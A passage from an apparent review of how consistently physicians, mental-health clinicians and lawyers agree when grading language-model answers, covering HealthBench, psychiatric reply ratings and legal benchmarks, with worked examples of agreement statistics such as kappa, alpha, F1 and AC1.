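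The wording of the criteria had a small effect on how often physicians split. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced more splits than those about a fact or a procedure, but the type of criterion, its length and the length of the answer together explained about 1.2% of the variation. The length of the criterion had no clear effect of its own. The three language models used to classify the criteria also gave different classifications often enough to make the comparison between types less reliable.

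In the last of these tests, the researchers tried to predict splits from the text by computer. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen split above a randomly chosen unanimous case. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that used simple features, including word counts and the number of graders, reached 0.58. Predictions from embeddings, which represent the meaning of each case's text as a list of 3,072 numbers, were no better than guessing, at 0.485. Other researchers had earlier predicted expert disagreement about photographs of diabetic eye disease with an AUC of 0.78. A blurred or borderline image may be easier to recognise than an answer that almost meets a criterion. General-purpose embeddings capture what a conversation is about, but physicians may split over whether "see a doctor soon" is urgent enough.

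### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest result came from labels that physicians had given some of the prompts in a separate consensus process. The labels distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty arises because the user has left something out or been unclear, as when a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. Irreducible uncertainty arises because medical knowledge does not settle the question, even when the description is complete.

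Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases from 711 prompts.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Splits | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Medical uncertainty alone made no detectable difference to how often physicians disagreed, although the interval still allows for a modest one. Physicians don't need to know the right treatment to agree that a good answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled. Agreement is harder when information about the patient is missing. One physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail patient on several drugs, and the same advice could be fine for the first and dangerous for the second. They may also disagree about whether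 the model should have asked for more information before answering.

A separate set of labels on 3,230 cases gave a similar result. Physicians split on 35.3% of the cases where the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% of the cases where it had enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of reducible uncertainty small because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. That figure measures how well the labels predict whether a given case will split, and it is low because physicians agree on 72% of cases even when information is missing. The effect on the number of splits is much larger. The 8,526 cases produced about 1,640 splits, and there would have been about 500 fewer, or almost a third, if the cases with reducible uncertainty had split at the 13.2% rate of those with none.

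It is less certain that filling the gaps would prevent those splits, because the comparison doesn't account for which criteria physicians were marking. Incomplete prompts probably come more often with criteria about asking for context, and those criteria may be harder to judge regardless of the prompt. A better test would add the missing details to the same prompts and have physicians rate the answers again. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) describes a similar experiment outside medicine. Extra context made model graders agree more about which of two answers was better, and sometimes did the same for human raters, though the size of the improvement varied.

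Filling every gap in the prompts would also change what the benchmark measures. Real patients leave out important details, and a good medical chatbot has to notice. If the prompt already gives the child's weight, physicians may agree about the dose, but their ratings no longer show whether the model would have asked for the weight. It would be better to keep some incomplete prompts and state in the criterion what the model should do about the missing information.

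### What two marks per case can't show

In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a mark, so a split was nearly always one against one, with no majority to suggest which verdict was more common. Two marks also hide many contested cases, because even if physicians overall were evenly divided on whether a criterion was met, two chosen at random would agree half the time. This makes splits harder to predict and weakens every test of their causes.

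The small number of marks also makes it harder to tell how the quality of an answer affects splits. Physicians split more often on answers of middling quality than on clearly good or bad ones, but part of this pattern is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" marks. If 98% of the marks in a group of two-physician cases are "met", at most 4% of the cases can be splits, because each split needs one "not met". When the researchers used a leave-one-out version of the quality score to reduce this problem, the share of variation it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Borderline answers probably cause some splits, but fewer than the original curve suggests.

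No physician rated the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, meaning a physician's own inconsistency from one rating to the next. Repeat ratings would give a direct estimate. For instance, if physicians changed 9% of their marks the second time, occasion noise would account for about 40% of the splits (9/22.5). Such checks are common in some areas of medicine, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) found them extremely uncommon in language processing research.

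Studies of other medical judgments suggest that the figure could be substantial. Dlugos and colleagues review a survey of surgeons in which at least a fifth of the answers changed over time on 12 of 19 test cases. Pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas use the pathology result to suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual. This guess may be too high, because atypia is among the hardest diagnoses for pathologists to reproduce, whereas many of HealthBench's cases are easy.

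### Do splits limit how well a model can grade?

When two physicians disagree, no single verdict can match both, so the 22.5% split rate caps the score any grader can achieve. That cap is well above the macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, although Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this score mainly reflects the split rate.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out the formula. For each verdict,

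F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For "not met", TP is the number of times the grader and the physician both mark "not met". FP counts the times only the grader does, and FN the times only the physician does. The calculation for "met" is the same. Averaging the two F1 scores prevents a grader that always marks "met" from scoring well. Such a grader would match 77% of the physicians' marks, almost as many as another physician would, but its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

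Suppose exactly two physicians rated each case, with 77% of all ratings "met" and a split on 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench. Since each split contributes one "met" and one "not met", both physicians must have said "met" on 65.75% of cases and "not met" on 11.75%.

If we treat one physician's marks as predictions of the other's, the F1 is 2 × 65.75 / (2 × 65.75 + 22.5) = 0.85 for "met" and 2 × 11.75 / (2 × 11.75 + 22.5) = 0.51 for "not met". The macro F1, which is the average of the two, is 0.68, so GPT-4.1's 0.709 is about what one would expect from another physician.

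An ideal grader would do better, with a macro F1 of 0.86. It would give the shared verdict on every unanimous case. On splits, where it can match only one of the two physicians, it would always choose "not met", because that verdict is rarer and missing it lowers the average more.

The ideal grader has an unfair advantage because it uses advance information about which cases these particular physicians will split on. Suppose instead that 45% of cases are contested, with every physician equally likely to say "met" or "not met". Half of these would produce a split, which gives the observed 22.5%. All physicians would mark another 54.5% of cases as "met" and the last 0.5% as "not met". A grader that could identify the contested cases, but not predict the marks, would still reach 0.75 by answering "not met" on every contested case.

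| Grader | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Another physician | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Recognises contested cases but can't foresee the marks | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Knows which cases will split | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

These figures are approximations that pool all criteria and ignore the few cases with more than two physicians. The published agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, so the limit must also vary by theme. The difference between 0.68 and 0.709 is therefore too small to be evidence that GPT-4.1 grades better than a physician. A grader could do better than a physician, though, because the gap between 0.68 and 0.86 is large enough to leave room for it.

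A model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other because a comparison between two physicians includes the noise of both, while a model that consistently gives the most common verdict adds less. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this with simulated raters who labelled each item partly at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of the labels and tested it on 100 new items, repeating the process 100 times. The raters' average F1 with each other was 0.58, and the model's average F1 with the raters was 0.67. The model could also score higher when one rater was stricter than the other. It lost this advantage when it had no access to something that strongly influenced both raters. An automated medical grader could fail in the same way if it missed a danger that physicians recognise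 at once.

Evidence from real medical graders is mixed. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.756, while nine versions of current model graders scored from 0.795 to 0.851. But Hisada and colleagues compared the models with final labels, set after a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. Against those same labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though they had an advantage because their marks had helped to determine the labels. On 52 of the original HealthBench conversations, model graders were compared with individual physicians' marks and reached only about 0.67, below the physicians' 0.728 with one another.

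*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, treats agreement between physicians as a realistic reference point for model graders. This is reasonable as long as developers don't stop improving a grader just because it reaches that level. They can learn more by scoring the unanimous cases separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. When two physicians disagree, either verdict matches one of them, so a grader can only increase its overall agreement with physicians by making fewer mistakes on the cases where they agree.

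## Why do clinicians diverge on replies to people in distress?

Clinicians disagree about replies to people in distress partly because they have different ideas of what a chatbot should do, and partly because rating forms often don't specify it. Panels whose rubric did specify it agreed much more. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report the lowest agreement, among three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 replies, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*.

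Psychiatrists disagree even about patients they have met. In field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, kappa between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply has less information, usually a short message from a person they cannot see or question.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. A man who drank too much might mention only that his after-work routine had become more elaborate, or say outright that he was drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

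The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together, going through the scales, practising on other replies and discussing their differences. Each then worked alone, grading every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. "Boundaries" covered how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI and when it recommended professional help. "Actionability" covered how practical its suggestions were.

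| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average, psychiatrist A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
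| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raises the figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, still "fair" at best.

The psychiatrists' grades were usually closer together than these numbers suggest. A and C gave the same grade a third of the time, and across the kinds of risk the typical grade was about half a point from the panel's average. As in MedHELM, the material may also have varied too little in quality to produce a high ICC, since most of the averages lie between 3.5 and 4.5.

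### Safety, engagement and culture

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the rating. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

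The clinicians differed most over whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few replies did this, and reasoned that a chatbot cannot know how isolated users are or whom they could turn to. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

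Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but defensible philosophies of care, so more calibration would not have reconciled them. This is convincing for boundaries, because C's stated rule fits C's grades, which were 2 for 332 of the 360 replies (92%). The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study cannot separate an outlook from one person's habits. The interviews came after the ratings, and the researchers used them to explain patterns they had already found. A and B had both described their theoretical orientation as "biopsychosocial", so asking about it beforehand would not have predicted their differences. No one rated the same reply twice, so the study cannot measure how much a psychiatrist's ratings of the same reply vary from one occasion to another.

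Some of the disagreement probably came from missing information, as it did in HealthBench. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and two raters may imagine different people. The researchers could have tested this, since they deliberately made some messages vaguer than others. They report disagreement by severity, condition, type of risk and model, but not by how openly the user described the problem.

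### What the negative alpha means

The psychiatrists' agreement on boundaries was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when some raters are consistently stricter than others.

Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Neither prefers any reply to any other, so their rankings cannot be opposed. The squared difference between their grades for the same reply is always 4. Two grades drawn from the whole pool differ only about half the time, so the average squared difference there is about 2:

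α = 1 − 4/2 = −1

Alpha can be negative even if two raters rank every reply in the same order. If one rater gives equal numbers of 3s, 4s and 5s and the other always scores two points lower, the squared difference for each reply is again 4, while the average squared difference across all pairs of ratings in the pool is about 3.33. Alpha is then 1 − 4/3.33 = −0.2. A negative alpha is therefore no evidence that raters ranked the replies in opposite orders. The result is close to the published figure only by coincidence, since the real panel had three members.

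The ICC is evidence against them. For the two raters in the second example, the ICC for exact agreement would be 0.25. It is positive because their grades rise and fall together, but low because one rater is much stricter. The psychiatrists' ICC for boundaries was also positive, at 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123), so their rankings were weakly aligned on average.

Jafari and colleagues also note that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170). But C also gave a 2 to about 89% of the other replies, so C's grade hardly depended on A's.

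The effect of a constant gap between raters depends on how the developer uses the grades. If raters only choose the better of two replies, as they do for many reward models, a strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choices. But if the developer sets a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, A passes practically every reply and C fails more than nine in ten. Averaging the grades does not help much. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which on this rubric means a reply with a partial disclaimer, though perhaps neither psychiatrist saw one. Adding raters would make the average more stable but no more meaningful, which is one reason Jafari and colleagues propose that models learn from the disagreement itself.

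The rubric probably contributed to the gap. It defined a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Neither definition fits a reply that recommends seeing a doctor and avoids diagnosis but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. Judging by the interviews, A gave such replies credit for the referral, while C marked them down for the missing disclaimer.

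Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would probably have brought the grades much closer together. A and C would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, so Jafari and colleagues are right that the dispute is partly about values. But the psychiatrists' values affected the grades as much as they did because the form combined the two questions in one scale.

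### Suicide, psychosis and the direction of the harm scale

Clinicians disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and psychosis, and to nearly the same degree. The average distance from the panel's mean was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations and 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts. The two categories on suicide and self-harm average about 0.58, as do the two on hallucinations and delusions. The paper's table therefore does not quite support the claim in its abstract that replies about suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other category.

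The lowest figure was 0.461, for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256, so it could be trivial or quite large. Disagreement was highest when the user's condition was severe (0.552), but it was slightly higher for mild conditions (0.512) than for moderate ones (0.497).

More seriously, the paper describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", but in the results Jafari and colleagues treat higher grades as signs of more harm. They conclude that C, who gave average grades of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, found the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate, and they see this as a sign of a coherent outlook.

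The psychiatrists could see the rubric as they rated, so they presumably used 5 for harmless replies. If so, C saw the least harm of the three and B saw the most. C's position could still be coherent, since a reply can be safe without helping much, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

This also makes it harder to correct for strictness, because each factor would need its own correction. C had the lowest overall average, 3.64 against 4.19 for A. Adding half a point to all of C's grades would bring the empathy grades closer to the others but push the harm grades above 5.

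### Panels that agreed more

Clinicians agreed much more closely in the validation of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). The comparable figure for the three psychiatrists, with all eight factors pooled, is 0.147.

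Language models simulated users with ten profiles, from people at no risk of suicide to people in immediate danger, and talked with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 for up to 20 turns. Six psychologists, counselors and therapists rated the 90 conversations, with three of them rating each one. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined the conversation's rating on each of five dimensions. The top rating was "best practice" and the worst was "high potential for harm", with "suboptimal but low potential for harm" in between. Dimensions that didn't apply to a conversation counted as "not relevant".

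All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings (74.7%), and pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The scoring rule makes such disagreements likely because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. If two clinicians disagree only about whether the chatbot should have given a crisis number, one can give the reply the best rating and the other the worst.

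Several features of the study probably raised agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, and at least one had helped write the user profiles. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The level of danger to the user also varied widely across conversations. A clinician who saw no sign of risk usually marked all five dimensions "not relevant", so one shared judgment could produce five matching ratings. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the common employer may have inflated their result and that clinicians elsewhere might agree less without the same training.

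Two raters reached a kappa of 0.80 in a study of replies to users with psychosis, although neither had clinical training. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, took 16 descriptions of patients from the clinical literature, had Claude rewrite them as messages from the patient, and collected replies from four models. The raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write the questions, and the team had reworded those that produced poor agreement in a trial.

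This kappa pools all 448 answers, so it can overstate how well the raters agree on the differences between replies. Suppose nearly every reply gives advice and almost none insults the user. Two raters could answer "yes" to every question about advice and "no" to every question about insults, and get a high kappa without distinguishing any reply from another. Separate figures for each question would show whether this happened.

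In the third study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), agreement varied greatly within one panel. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two raters from a university's counseling program checked 60 of the replies for nine behaviors and rated the strength of each one they found from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the nine behaviors into three scores.

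| Score | What the reply does | Weighted kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | comforts the user and accepts their feelings | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.90) |
| Reframe | offers another way of seeing the situation | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.85) |
| Endorse | agrees with the user's account of events or judgment of other people | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.64) |

There were only 60 replies, so the exact values are uncertain. The low figure for endorsement is still notable because Chi and colleagues deliberately chose replies that varied widely in endorsement, which normally makes agreement easier.

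Endorsement is hard to recognise because it can sound like comfort. "It makes sense that you feel betrayed" accepts a feeling, while "He betrayed you" accepts the user's version of events. "Anyone would feel betrayed after that" could be either. The raters did not have to decide whether endorsement was good for the user, so different philosophies of care are less likely to explain their disagreement than that of the three psychiatrists. Clinicians can also disagree about what a reply is doing, as well as whether it should do it.

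### OpenAI's clinicians and written guides

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI asked clinicians a much broader question, whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If half the replies were rated undesirable, the equivalent kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, it would be about 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI doesn't report how many replies were rated undesirable, so readers can't tell which range is closer.

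More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work by writing ideal answers, analysing or rating the models' replies, or advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies and found that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o. This comparison can be useful even though the clinicians often disagreed, because if the same people rated both models, a strict clinician would have been equally strict with each.

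As well as using the clinicians' verdicts, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad ways of responding. It had outside experts review its definitions, then used the guides to train the model and measure its behavior. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied with the guides 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version.

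The 92% is higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but it measures compliance with OpenAI's definition of a good reply. A model could follow the guide perfectly and still give replies that some clinicians consider wrong. OpenAI says it tracks disagreement to learn where professional opinions differ, but it doesn't explain how it chooses between those opinions when it writes the guide.

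### When the rubric settles the question

| Study | Raters | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | How good or harmful is the reply on eight factors, from 1 to 5? | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| OpenAI | psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians | Is the reply desirable? | 71% to 77% |
| Chi and colleagues | 2 clinically trained raters | Is each of nine behaviors present, and how strongly? | weighted κ 0.40 to 0.80 |
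| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Which of 30 specific items apply? | α 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 raters without clinical training | Does the reply do any of seven things? | κ 0.80 |

The counseling raters agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did. Their weighted kappa for soothing was 0.80, while the psychiatrists' ICC for empathy, a similar quality, was 0.204. The choice of statistic explains little of this difference, because the version of weighted kappa that Chi and colleagues used is usually close to the ICC for exact agreement. The counseling raters may have agreed more because the soothing score combines three behaviors, so careless mistakes partly cancel. Some of the replies also came from a model told to act as a friend or a therapist, which may have given the raters clearer differences to notice.

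Professional training can't be the whole explanation either, since the two raters in the psychosis study had no clinical background and agreed as closely as any other group. Training may still help with a given task. When Chi and colleagues gave members of the public a simplified version of their form, agreement between individual raters was below 0.3 on all three scores. The raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians and had tried out the questions beforehand, which may have made up for their lack of training.

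The most likely explanation is that the panels with high agreement had narrower questions and more help interpreting them. No study varied these factors separately, so the effect of each is unknown. A direct test would have the same clinicians rate the same replies twice, once using general scales and once using specific questions.

Whoever writes a specific question has to settle the underlying dispute, as with Google's yes-or-no checklist. On the VERA-MH form, a chatbot that fails to tell users it is an AI is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm" for boundaries, provided it makes no worse mistake. Bentley and colleagues chose that rating when they wrote the rubric, after consulting clinical guidelines, outside experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Psychiatrists A and C could both have applied the rule correctly and still disagreed about whether it was right. Jafari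 and colleagues worry that long calibration would measure conformity to the group, and the same objection applies here. An alpha of 0.77 shows that trained clinicians can apply the rubric consistently, but not that clinicians in general would endorse its rules.

The rules can differ even when clinicians helped write them. OpenAI published an example of what it considers a good reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply includes a plain statement that nothing outside him can do this, breathing and grounding exercises, strong encouragement to contact a professional or a crisis line, and a question about which part of the experience frightens him most. By the criteria of Reese and colleagues, the reply is right to recommend professional help and avoid validating the delusion. But it also challenges the delusion, gives advice other than a referral, and encourages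 the user to keep talking, all of which they count as unsafe.

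## How often do lawyers agree about a model's legal work?

Lawyers agree fairly closely about a model's legal work when they mark it against a reference answer, and hardly at all when they judge whether a rewritten clause keeps its legal meaning. Published agreement figures range from an alpha of 0.10 to an AC1 of 0.96. The panels have two to six people, far fewer than HealthBench's. Only one of the five panels compared here consisted entirely of licensed lawyers, and one consisted entirely of students.

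### Exam answers

Law exams suit this kind of study because professors have already written reference answers to them. For *LEXAM* (2025), Fan, Ni and colleagues collected questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich and had language models answer them. Three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law and at least some doctoral training marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The mark depended on how much of the reference answer the model had reproduced, so half of the relevant content earned about 5 points. The experts did not penalize extra material that was legally sound, but they deducted points for errors according to how serious they judged them to be.

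The average correlation between two experts' marks was 0.70, and their weighted kappa was 0.49. Fan and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, but a kappa of 0.49 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. Two experts' marks for the same answer differed by an average of 1.95 points.

The two statistics differ because raters can rank answers alike without marking them alike. Suppose two lawyers mark four answers:

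| Answer | First lawyer | Second lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 7 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, because the second lawyer's marks rise in step with the first's. But the second lawyer is three points stricter, and the weighted kappa is 0.53. If the pass mark is 6, the first lawyer passes three answers and the second passes one. The quadratic version of weighted kappa is linked to the correlation r by a formula:

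κ = r × 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two lawyers' marks, and d is the difference between their averages. The fraction equals 1 only if both lawyers' marks have the same average and spread. Otherwise kappa is lower than the correlation.

Rescaling each Zurich expert's marks to the same average and spread would raise their weighted kappa from 0.49 to about 0.70. So roughly two-fifths of the shortfall from perfect agreement came from differences in how the experts used the scale, and the rest came from disagreement about which answers were better.

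One pair of experts resembled the two lawyers in the table. That pair had the highest correlation of the three (0.75) but also the largest average gap between marks (2.14 points), and its weighted kappa was only 0.45. All three figures would fit one expert consistently marking about two points more strictly than the other, although one may also have used a wider range of marks.

Fan and colleagues also tested how close one expert's mark comes to the average of the other two. For comparison, they used a hypothetical grader that gives every answer a 3. On about half of the answers, it came as close to that average as the third expert did. A fixed mark can't distinguish good answers from bad, and its errors may be large, but the result shows how far an expert's marks can be from those of two colleagues.

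The study's model grader takes the lowest mark given by three language models. Its mark was closer than the third expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks on 68% to 74% of the answers, depending on which expert it was compared with. Some of this advantage may be due to differences in strictness, because an expert who marks two points lower than the others will rarely be the closest to their average, however well that expert knows the law.

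Agreement was higher in *GREEKBARBENCH*, by Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), which uses questions from the exam that Greek law graduates must pass to become attorneys. Two licensed lawyers marked five models' answers to 87 questions. They gave each answer three marks from 1 to 10, for its grasp of the facts, the articles of law it cited and its analysis. The average alpha was 0.74, which is high enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Alpha falls when one rater is consistently stricter, so the lawyers must have used the scale similarly as well as ranked the answers alike.

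Giving separate marks for facts, articles and analysis may have helped the lawyers agree. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant uses pure acid from a mislabelled bottle and burns a patient's face. According to the reference answer, the assistant is liable for her own negligence and the dermatologist is liable as her employer. If a model described the accident correctly but overlooked the employer's liability, two lawyers could both give it a high mark for facts and lower marks for articles and analysis. If they could give only one mark, like the Zurich experts, they might agree on all of this and still choose different marks because they weighed the three parts differently.

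The two Greek lawyers had other advantages. They helped design the scoring system and highlighted the passages in the reference answers that mattered for each mark. Their questions came from five areas of Greek law, while the 50 Zurich answers covered 32 subfields, and few lawyers know that many equally well. A wider range of answer quality is less likely to explain the difference, because both studies included answers from weak models.

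Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether the lawyers would rank the models alike, using a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of models, a statistical test on each lawyer's marks gives a value near 0 if the first model clearly scored higher, near 1 if the second clearly did, and about 0.5 if neither did. The measure is 1 minus the average gap between the two lawyers' values. If the test gives 0.05 for one lawyer and 0.25 for the other, that pair contributes 0.80. The lawyers' overall figure was 0.85, which should be compared with 0.67 rather than 0, because unrelated values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would average 0.67 on this measure.

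### Compliance and legal meaning

Without a reference answer, raters have to settle the legal question themselves. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), raters assessed whether fictional AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of the technical documentation a company might give to an assessor, covering uses such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. The raters graded the probability that each system complied with one article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Because they were judging the systems the model described, their agreement doesn't show how well lawyers agree about a model's own legal analysis.

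The panel consisted of two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student, and three of the six rated each excerpt. Their alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's lower limit. Agreement was probably easier than it would be on real documents, because the researchers had told the model to describe some systems as compliant and others as having a specific violation. Even so, the raters gave one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for its risk management, which are opposite ends of the scale.

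Marino and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that legal judgments are subjective, particularly under a law so new that no court had interpreted it and the technical standards were unfinished. The second is that two of the raters had opposite biases, one scoring about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high. Without those two, alpha would be 0.786. The researchers were right to keep them in the data, because removing the most unusual raters after seeing their scores nearly always raises agreement.

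Agreement was far lower in *JUDGEBERT*, by Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms in simpler French. Five law students compared each rewrite with the original and scored from 1 to 10 how well it kept the legal meaning, which the researchers defined as conveying the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. The students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and their alpha was 0.10.

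The scoring method probably made the students' disagreements larger. A student first chose one of three brackets, "accurate" (7 to 10), "seems imprecise" (2 to 6) or "off-track" (1), and then took a point off the top of the bracket for each error. Two students could therefore find the same two errors in a rewrite and still score it 8 and 4, because one's first impression was "accurate" and the other's was "seems imprecise".

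The students could also disagree about what counted as an error. Beauchemin and colleagues note that "automobile" and "vehicle" differ in meaning in Quebec law, since a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Yet their guide says that replacing one word with the other throughout a passage is not a "consistency" error. One student might therefore accept the change, while another deducts a point under a different heading, such as "confusion".

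Some passages were also hard to judge because the students saw them without the surrounding text. One original passage deletes part of an exclusion "under the following conditions", and the rewrite says "under certain conditions". The change may be harmless if the conditions are listed immediately below, but the students had to guess whether they were.

Three of the students gave similar scores, with many 10s, while the other two gave more 1s. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may have led some students to infer the context and the relevant case law. That is possible, but a difference in strictness would produce the same pattern of scores.

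The alpha of 0.10 may exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers used the same software to measure agreement on which of 18 types of clause each passage was, and those types have no order. If the software also treated the ten scores as unordered, it counted near misses as full disagreements. The 0.10 would then not be comparable with the Greek lawyers' 0.74 if that figure was calculated with partial credit for near misses. The students' alpha for the type of clause was 0.55, so they agreed much more on what a passage was than on whether the rewrite had preserved it.

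### Near-perfect agreement and top marks

The highest figure comes from *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), in which two language models read paragraphs from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and stated the legal rule in each. One statement, for example, was that a particular article obliges a country to recognise a judgment forwarded to it and carry out the sentence. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a PhD in law rated 100 of these statements. They checked whether each had the three parts that a statement of law needs, scored it from 1 to 3 on qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source, and then gave it an overall score.

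Xu and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.96 for the raters, although their paper also gives it as 0.94. They chose AC1 because most scores were 3s, which can make kappa low even when raters usually agree (the kappa paradox). But when most scores are the same, AC1 can be very high even if the raters' scores are unrelated to one another.

Take "fact independence", which measures whether a statement is free of details about the particular dispute. The average score was 2.96, which is what one would get if 96% of the scores were 3s and 4% were 2s. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would match 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of the time. With two possible scores, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%, so

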